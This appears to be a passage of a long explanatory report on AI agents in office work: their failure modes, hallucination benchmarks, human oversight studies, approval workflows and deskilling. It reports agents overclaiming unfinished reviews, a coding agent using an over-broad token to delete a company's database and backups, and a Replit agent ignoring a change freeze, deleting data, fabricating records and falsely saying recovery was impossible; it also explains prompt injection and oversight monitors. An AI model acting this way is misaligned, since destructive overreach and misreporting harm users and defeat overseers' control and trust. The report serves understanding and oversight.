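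The agent may start with a wrong plan. If a manager asks it to "clear the disputed invoices", it might plan to pay them all, when the manager wanted the disputes settled first. Lin and colleagues trace such plans to vague requests, to long instructions where the agent relies too heavily on the latest part, and to steps it omits, adds or puts in the wrong order. IMDA suggests having the agent summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it begins.

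An agent may also call a tool that doesn't exist, such as a bank-account checker that nobody has installed. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models 60 test requests each, with and without software that enforced a fixed format for tool calls. The models invented a tool 3 times with the software and 34 times without it. A fuller set of software checks blocked all 322 hallucinated calls of every type in the experiment. Users hardly need to learn to recognise this failure if the seller has built the agent properly.

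Wrong inputs are harder to block. The agent uses the correct tool but gives it an invented order number, or an account number with two digits swapped. The software accepts the entry because it has the right format, and the clerk has no reason to doubt it unless she opens the original document.

Finally, an agent may report work it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by the Tara Research Team, asked coding agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent failed to read every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. An invoice agent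 could similarly report three duplicates among 200 old invoices after opening only 140.

### Other failures and their signs

Some failures have little to do with making things up. An agent stuck in a loop might keep trying to log in to the bank until the bank locks the account. An agent that relies on outdated policy may apply last year's approval limit because nobody replaced the document in its memory. An agent that reasons inconsistently may reject one invoice for lacking an order number and accept a similar one the next day.

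IMDA classes an action as unauthorised if it falls outside the agent's permitted scope. This includes acting without an approval that company policy or a direct instruction requires, even if the action is correct.

An agent can also follow instructions hidden in an email, document or web page. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the content it reads as text, and may fail to distinguish between them. The forged email that cost the wholesaler €18,400 was different because it gave the agent false information rather than an instruction. The user may never see the hidden text, and finding out how it got in is a job for specialists.

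| Failure | What the user sees | Check that exposes it | Can a non-expert make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False plan | Sensible-looking steps that miss the point of the request | Compare the plan with the written procedure | Yes, if there is a procedure |
| Non-existent tool | An error message, or a missing result | Software compares each call with the list of real tools | No, but the software can |
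| Wrong input | A normal-looking entry | Open the original document | Yes, for a few entries |
| Work not done | A report that the job is finished | Look for the result, or for each step in the log | Usually the result; the log may need explaining |
| Loop | A long delay, or the same message again and again | Count repeated attempts in the log | Yes, or an automatic alert can do it |
| Outdated policy | A confident decision under an old rule | Compare the policy's date with the current version | Yes, if the agent names its source |
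| Inconsistent reasoning | Different decisions on similar cases | Compare similar cases, or run one case twice | Partly, because cases may differ in ways that matter |
| Action beyond permission | Often nothing until the damage appears | Compare the log with the agent's permissions | Rarely, so blocking it beforehand is better |
| Hidden instructions | An action that nobody requested | Trace the action back to a user's request | She may notice the action but not the cause |

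Most checks a non-expert can make depend on something the employer or seller has to supply, such as a written procedure, a readable log or a link to the original document. A clerk trained to compare an invoice's quantity with the delivery note can't do so if only the agent can open delivery notes.

### How one invented figure becomes a wrong order

IMDA gives the example of a hallucinated stock figure that leads to orders for too much or too little. Suppose the wholesaler has a second agent, which reorders goods when stocks run low. Saucepans have sold out, so the company buys 240 at €45 each, and all of them arrive. When the invoice for €10,800 comes in, the invoice agent tries to open the delivery note, gets an error and enters 24 as the quantity received. People then have several chances to notice:

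1. The log shows a failed lookup followed by a quantity with no source. An accountant who samples the log could spot this, but the next sample is three weeks away.
2. The clerk approves the payment, which is correct, because the company did receive €10,800 worth of saucepans. Her screen doesn't show the quantity received. If it showed "ordered 240, received 24", she wouldn't need any training to stop and ask.
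3. The stock record says 24. A warehouse worker walking past the shelf can see ten times that many, but has no reason to look at the record.
4. That night the stock agent subtracts 24 from its target of 240 and drafts an order for another 216, worth €9,720. The buyer who approves it sees a correct subtraction. She could catch the mistake if she remembered last week's delivery or if the screen reminded her of it.
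5. The supplier emails to ask whether the second order is a mistake. The invoice agent replies that it isn't, since the order agrees with the stock record. A person who read the email would probably have checked the shelf.
6. The second delivery arrives, and the warehouse has 456 saucepans and nowhere to put them.

By the fourth step, a buyer who had learned to look for invented facts would see an ordinary order, because the stock agent had calculated correctly from the figure it had. The only direct sign of the hallucination was in the log at the first step. The warehouse worker had the best evidence but might never have had any AI training.

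The company could have prevented the whole sequence with a software rule that refuses any quantity without a delivery note. The rule would cause a delay whenever a note failed to open, but a much shorter one than returning 216 saucepans.

### Two deleted databases

In the two best-known incidents, agents destroyed data that their users had tried to protect. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

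The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Techzine reports that the agent hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by itself, using an access token meant for a limited function that in practice gave broad powers over the company's systems at Railway. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, a security vendor's account, adds that the token came from an unrelated task and that the deletion required no confirmation.

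*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. A good course would recommend such instructions, but the company apparently didn't realise how much the token allowed. Knowing the signs of agent failure would have been little use during those nine seconds, but a warning about the token beforehand might have saved the database.

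The agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted anything, since an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

The other incident happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says the agent then fabricated data "to cover up the error", although the motive is hard to establish. Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him he couldn't restore the database, which turned out to be false.

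Lemkin had told the agent what to avoid. But the freeze was evidently only an instruction, which the agent could ignore, and he may not have known how little it protected him. Both accounts come largely from the customers, who had reason to blame the software, but they still support IMDA's preference for hard limits over written instructions.

### Current rates of hallucination and error

Published hallucination rates for 2026 range from under 1% to almost half, mostly because they measure different things. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The rate is based only on the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and shows how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering only in part. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100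 questions correctly and has a rate of 10% gives four wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

OpenAI's own test put GPT-6 Astra at 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI hadn't even published the number of test items. The improvement is large on either set of figures, but a buyer can't tell how much of it would carry over to invoices.

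*AgenticFinBench* (2026) is closer to the clerk's work, since it tests agents on 230 financial questions based on real requests. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, between 0.03% and 2.38% of individual claims were hallucinations. The share of answers with at least one hallucination was higher, from 0.9% to 47.0%, because an answer contains many claims. If one claim in 200 is false and an answer makes 60 claims, the answer has about a 26% chance of containing a false one. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.9%, or about two answers in 230, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running on an agent program called Pi reached 41.7%. The test counts a claim as a hallucination only if nothing in the agent's records supports it and outside evidence refutes it, so it misses other factual errors.

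The clerk needs to know the error rate for her own agent, using its own tools on her suppliers' invoices. The wholesaler could estimate this roughly by checking 300 past invoices by hand. If it found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to four wrong invoices a day out of 400.

### Whether a list of failures can keep up

Teaching failures as a list has some advantages. A user who has never heard of hallucination may assume that a precise number came from a real source, and one lesson can correct that. The categories of failure also change more slowly than the models. A wrong account number does the same damage whichever model produced it, and opening the original document is as good a check as it was two years ago.

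But a list of failures can easily direct users' attention to the wrong ones. Staff who learned in early 2026 to watch for invented tools may now have software that blocks those tools. As failures become rarer, they also become harder to remember, and users get less practice at recognising them. A user who reads 20 answers a week would see a false claim in about nine of them at the worst rate in *AgenticFinBench*, but would wait more than five weeks for one at the best rate.

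Users also learn to distrust claims without a source, but such claims can be true. In *AgenticFinBench*, 14.78% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but had no support in the agent's own records. A clerk who checks several of these and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking, and then miss a false one. For payments, it would be safer to require a source for every figure, even if it is likely to be right.

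The evidence is mixed on whether the remaining errors are harder to see. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for code that couldn't exist or that relied on invented components. In 21% of the hallucinations, the code ran and the model expressed no doubt, so the only fault was that the code didn't do what it was said to do. Such errors are much harder to find than a lawyer's invented citation, which anyone can look up. However, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates flagged a problem in 29% of their hallucinations before going ahead, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. The trend for models that hallucinated less to give more warnings was only suggestive across all 17.

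Users can't yet simply rely on other AI models to catch an agent's hallucinations. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as detectors and found that they had much more trouble spotting agent hallucinations than false facts in ordinary text. To catch an agent hallucination, a checker has to compare the user's instructions with the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results over many steps. Newer models may do better, but a clerk checking the agent's work has to make the same comparison with only a minute per invoice.

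The refreshers in IMDA's syllabus help only if someone finds out what new mistakes the agent makes. The seller should therefore tell customers when it changes the model, and customers should retest the agent on their own work before updating the training. The importer's owner could keep his list of failures to one page and spend the rest of the hour showing the office manager where to find the original delivery notes.

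## Whether trained people catch an agent's errors

An office manager who knows where the delivery notes are can still approve a payment without opening one. Employers who train staff and governments that require human oversight assume that a prepared person will notice most of an agent's mistakes. Early tests of this assumption, mainly on doctors and programmers, have had fairly discouraging results.

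### Four conditions for effective oversight

Overseers can catch an error only if they can see what matters, understand it, have the authority to act on it, and have enough time. In the EU AI Act, Article 14 and Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*) cover the first three conditions, but neither explicitly mentions time. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, points out that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

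If one of the four conditions is missing, the other three may not be enough. The clerk who approved the €18,400 payment to a thief understood invoices and had the power to refuse, but her screen didn't show the new bank account. Even if it had, she would still have needed five minutes to phone the supplier and a manager who accepts late payments.

Training mostly improves understanding. It can't supply an account number missing from the screen or give people more time to check the agent's work, so a company that responds to every missed error with another course may be addressing the wrong problem.

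### Trusting an agent too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience helped, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than this simulated one, so the figures don't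 show how often radiologists go wrong in a hospital.

The opposite of automation bias is rejecting sound output, which researchers often call under-reliance. A clerk who blocks a correct payment makes a supplier wait, and a doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis may harm a patient. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. The advice had been correct in about two-thirds of those cases, so the override rate alone does not show whether people are catching errors.

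The experiment also varied how the advice appeared on screen. With one interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, although the drop in overrides may be due to chance. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI's advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

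Training could easily lead people to reject sound actions too, so a fair test has to count those rejections as well as the faults people catch.

### What Article 14 requires

Overseers of high-risk systems need practical means of control as well as the understanding and awareness that an employer can teach. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure.

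An agent is harder to stop safely than a system that only gives advice. If a recruiter stops a screening agent halfway through, it may already have sent rejections to some applicants and moved others to the wrong list. A safe state would presumably be one where she can see how far the agent got and it sends nothing more.

Providers can build these measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to carry out, and they should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

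The Act requires only awareness of automation bias, and a person can know about a bias without being able to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn about the bias in the manual, but the employer decides whether a recruiter reviews 20 applications a day or 200. Reed and colleagues also argue that organisations must prevent rubber-stamping through their own training and processes.

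*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that accurate systems are harder to supervise because users come to trust them and notice fewer failures. This is plausible, but an accurate system also produces fewer failures to miss. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and the overseer catches 80% of the errors, 0.2% of all actions are uncaught errors. If a better agent gets 0.1% wrong and the overseer catches only 40%, the figure is 0.06%, so the company is safer even though the overseer catches a much smaller share of the errors.

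### Singapore's approval requests and audits

IMDA's checkpoints cover high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. At each one, IMDA recommends that the agent show people a short, clear request instead of long logs or raw data, with details such as the action's risk or a confidence score. A yes or no is enough for opening a database, but for a plan with many steps, the overseer may do better to edit the plan before the agent starts. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written justification before the overseer approves or rejects them.

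Besides training overseers, IMDA wants companies to audit them regularly. Version 1.5 of the framework added override rates and response times as indicators for these audits. A low override rate may mean overseers are approving everything automatically, and very fast approvals can be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for overseers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

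Tencent's CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the company's own engineers use, puts some of this into practice. It reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, is permanent for the project or command. The agent also asks before making network requests. Rules determine whether it can use an outside tool freely, after asking, or not at all, and each newly connected tool server goes through a trust check before first use.

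Engineers or their organisations can adjust these defaults to suit the project. They might allow routine edits to a prototype that has no access to live systems, and require more approvals where the agent could reach passwords or customer data. Tencent also monitors commands that users have already allowed. For example, if an engineer has approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent later tries a similar one that also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

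This monitoring is important because a permanent approval prevents many interruptions, but one given in haste stays in effect. CodeBuddy's plain-language explanations help engineers understand complex commands, though if the same model writes the command and the explanation, one misunderstanding could affect both. IMDA's case study describes these features but gives no figures on how many bad commands the engineers catch.

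### The arithmetic of approval

Catching faults is difficult partly because they are rare. Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 200 approval requests a day, and 1% of them are faulty. She catches 80% of the faults and wrongly stops 5% of the sound actions. These invented figures are fairly generous to her.

On an average day she receives 200 requests, two of them faulty. She catches 1.6 of the faulty requests, misses 0.4 and wrongly stops 9.9 sound ones. Only 14% of her stops are justified, so her colleagues may well complain about the delays, even though she is doing the job quite well.

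If fatigue halves her detection rate to 40%, she catches 0.8 faults a day and misses 1.2, three times as many as before. If she still stops 5% of the sound actions, only about 7% of the actions she stops are faulty.

The company could instead ask for approval only when an action is high-stakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 requests are high-stakes, faults are as common among them as among the rest, and with so few requests she again catches 80% of the faults. To compare the arrangements, suppose also that a high-stakes fault costs €5,000 and any other fault costs €50.

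| Arrangement | Faults caught per day | Faults that get through | Sound actions stopped | Daily cost of faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 200, alert | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.9 | €218 |
| Reviews all 200, tired | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.9 | €654 |
| Reviews 20 high-stakes requests, alert | 0.16 | 1.84 | 1.0 | €290 |

Reviewing only the high-stakes requests lets more faults through than either of the other arrangements, but it costs less than half as much as having a tired reviewer check everything and requires a tenth as many approvals. With these detection rates, it is the better choice whenever a high-stakes fault costs more than nine times as much as an ordinary one.

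The comparison depends on sorting the actions correctly. The wholesaler's invoice agent entered 24 saucepans instead of 240 in what looked like a routine stock entry, and the error led to an unnecessary order for €9,720. The comparison also assumes that the reviewer stays alert when she sees a high-stakes fault only once a week, which is also uncertain.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in using override rates to audit people. The alert reviewer who checks everything rejects 5.75% of requests and catches eight faults in a five-day week. Someone who rejected requests at random could have the same override rate but would catch only about one fault every nine working days.

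### How often programmers notice a dangerous command

In the best available test on an actual agent, people did much worse than the invented reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

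Reviewers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the average rate, a reviewer who received two dangerous commands a day would catch one roughly every four days.

Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Anthropic doesn't report how many sound commands the check would have wrongly blocked in the same test, which a buyer would also need to know. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A programmer might be more careful with her own company's database, although the drop over the session suggests that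 repetition would make her less careful too.

Data on ordinary users is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were faulty. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Programmers know better than anyone whether a plan matches what they want, but a permission request interrupts their work over a technical detail that is nearly always harmless.

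Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

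### Trials with trained doctors

Anthropic didn't test whether training would have helped. The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, much longer than any training most office workers are likely to get. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

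Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

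This shows that 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect the doctors. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse.

The same limitation applies to a more encouraging trial. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors in Pakistan completed similar cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using only conventional resources. The paper concludes that doctors need AI education, but the trial measured only the effect of access to the model. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. They may have rejected or not read some of its good advice, so trained people can also lose accuracy by relying on a model too little.

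People who know the subject seem somewhat better at catching an AI's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI showed a wrong label with no explanation, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI added written reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. Tutors did better than the public in most of the other conditions, so this result may be an anomaly, but it fits the concern that a fluent explanation can lead an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Expertise may also fade if people stop doing the work themselves.

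*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists were considerably more accurate overall with AI than without it. They became less accurate after seeing the AI's assessment in only 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. But these are percentages of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and there was no error to adopt. Measuring automation bias would require knowing how often the pathologists followed the AI when it was wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that an accurate system can help specialists on balance, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

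### Warnings, confidence and forced reflection

Some shorter interventions have worked. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a brief warning that such models can be told to persuade people and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in beliefs by about half and didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

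That is a large effect for a few sentences, perhaps because they warned of a specific tactic that the reader was about to meet. But a sceptical reader can resist persuasion by keeping her opinion, which is easier than working out whether the amount on an invoice is right, as an overseer has to do.

Other lessons mainly change how people feel about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. Trust in AI fell in both groups. Self-ratings can reflect confidence as well as knowledge, so an employer who surveys staff after a course can't tell from their ratings whether they learned more or only became more confident.

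In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants overestimated their scores by four points on average. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers didn't assign anyone to training, so confident people may simply have been more likely to learn about AI. Still, a course could do harm if it leaves the clerk certain that she would notice a made-up order number.

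Citations can create false confidence too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. The causation may partly run the other way, since a physician who already believes the advice may be more likely to think its source supports it. If the invoice agent gives a source for every figure, the clerk can check the figures more easily, but she may also feel that she doesn't need to.

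One remedy is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made participants decide for themselves first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. IMDA's written justification for high-risk actions works similarly. It would probably lose its value if the clerk had to write 200 justifications a day, because she would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

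A more targeted approach is to tell people where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a rating produced by three language models from different families. That half scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

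The trial doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light produced the effect. The traffic light seems more likely, because it separated suspicious cases from sound ones, which a general warning can't do. The traffic light would fail if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. It may also be harder to build for agents, because other models have trouble detecting their hallucinations.

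### How supervision changes with experience

Outside experiments, people seem to change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, however, users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between instructions).

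Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. This interpretation is reasonable, and the later test with 1,053 testers supports it indirectly, because people who stop approving every command may not give up much protection.

But users don't always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or had changed their minds. The data also can't show how many errors nobody interrupted. People who stay for 750 sessions probably had good results early on, so experience may not have caused the whole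 difference.

Stepping in works best when the agent is slow and its mistakes are reversible. Nobody could have interrupted the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic's business customers ran through its public interface appeared irreversible, but prior approval matters most for those actions. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably in part because complex tasks have too many steps to approve.

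The agent can do part of the checking by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. A question such as "Which of these two accounts should I pay?" shows the clerk what to check. But an agent asks only when it detects some uncertainty, so its questions do little to expose a false entry that it treats as certain.

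This evidence all comes from one company's data, and Claude itself classified the sessions. It mostly concerns programmers, who can often run the code to see whether it works. An accounts clerk has no equivalent test, so her interruptions may not improve with experience in the same way.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people catch so few errors, laws that require human oversight may do more harm than good. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people can't perform the oversight these policies ask of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them. They also give the public a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability when an algorithm causes harm. The overseer may then get the blame for an error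 she had little chance of catching.

Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system.

The evidence since 2022 supports much of the first step. Testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and doctors with 20 hours of training did worse when the advice they received was flawed. But the traffic-light trial improved people's scores, so the evidence doesn't show that people can't oversee AI at all. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems an agency would have rejected if it couldn't point to a human reviewer. Green was also writing about governments. A private company has no democratic review, though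 its directors could demand the same evidence before they approve an agent.

One reply to Green is that better design can make oversight work. The traffic lights are the best evidence for this, and showing the clerk that a bank account has changed would be a simple improvement. Yet the richer interfaces in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* didn't help people separate good advice from bad. More information helps only if it bears on the error, and designers don't always know beforehand which errors will occur.

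Another response is to ask people for fewer approvals. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* gives two examples from Singapore. Dayos's helpdesk agent needs approval only for some types of request, and GovTech used the first phase of its coding agents to find ways to reduce the mental load on the people who approve their actions. Neither example includes a measured detection rate. Fewer approvals protect a company only if hard limits or automated checks cover everything that people no longer review.

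Companies can also test their overseers, which would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The wholesaler could plant two false payment requests a week among the clerk's real ones and cancel any that she approves. If she caught 80 of the roughly 100 planted in a year, her true detection rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. After three months the range would be twice as wide, so a company that wants a quick answer should pool the results of several reviewers.

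Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, and staff may resent them as traps. If the company punishes staff for missing one, they will protect themselves by stopping every payment. It should therefore use the results to improve the screens and the workload, and record wrongly rejected payments as well. It also has to decide before the test what it will do about a bad result. If its clerks catch only 14% of the planted faults even with better screens and more time, it should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and remove the agent's power to change bank details.

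## How people lose skills, or never gain them, when AI does the work

Planted payment requests measure how well a clerk checks an agent's work today, but not whether she was better at it three years ago, before the agent began matching every invoice, or whether her successor will ever be as good. In its advice on tradecraft, IMDA assumes that losing skills and never gaining them are both real risks. The evidence on these risks comes mostly from hospitals, classrooms and short online experiments, and it is less settled than many warnings about AI suggest.

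### Four explanations for a missing skill

Suppose an accounts office's AI agent breaks down for a week and nobody there can match invoices to purchase orders by hand. One clerk may have done this well for ten years and then lost the skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A colleague who joined last year may never have learned, because the agent was already doing the work that would have taught him, which is called never-skilling. The clerk might recover the skill with a few days' practice, but the colleague would have to learn it from scratch. His problem is also harder to notice, because he has no earlier performance to compare with.

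Experienced people can also experience never-skilling, which is failing to gain a skill because AI does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) treats a person as a learner in a particular field at a particular time, so a programmer with 20 years' experience is a learner again when she takes up an unfamiliar tool.

People can also learn the wrong thing from AI. Medical educators sometimes call this mis-skilling. If the agent lets every difference under €50 through, a new clerk may conclude that the company tolerates such differences, even if its contracts don't. When he matches invoices by hand, he could then quickly and confidently approve incorrect ones.

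Finally, the office may no longer need the skill. Few accountants can add a long column of figures in their heads as fast as their predecessors could, and this rarely matters. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, give the example of drivers who switch to automatic cars and forget how to change gear. They consider the loss a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails. By that standard, forgetting how invoices work matters a good deal for a clerk who still approves payments.

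### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation," the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to cause this problem. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated these plants partly because they considered human operators unreliable. But they could automate only what they knew how to automate, so the operators kept the remaining tasks and also had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

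Her argument about skill has four steps:

1. Automation takes over the routine cases, which used to give operators most of their practice.
2. People lose skills they don't use, and they build working knowledge by acting and seeing what happens.
3. Operators now take over only when something has gone wrong, and these situations often require more skill than usual.
4. Operators therefore have the least practice when they need the most skill.

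Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually. Their successors won't have those skills, so a company may run an automated plant for years before it notices that skills have been lost. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

The wholesaler's office could easily follow this pattern. If the agent handles 392 of the day's 400 invoices, the other eight will be the ones with missing orders, disputed quantities or suspicious bank details. Before the agent, a new clerk processing 100 invoices a day would have seen 25,000 in a 250-day working year, most of them ordinary. Now he would see 2,000, nearly all of them odd, and have little chance to learn what a normal invoice looks like.

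The comparison with a control room is imperfect. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, whereas a clerk can often hold a payment and look up the procedure, so forgetting it is less dangerous. But an operator usually has an alarm. No alarm goes off when an agent makes up an order number, so the clerk needs skill to notice the problem as well as to fix it. Bainbridge's paper was a reasoned argument and didn't measure how quickly people lose skills at work.

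### The accountants who lost their software

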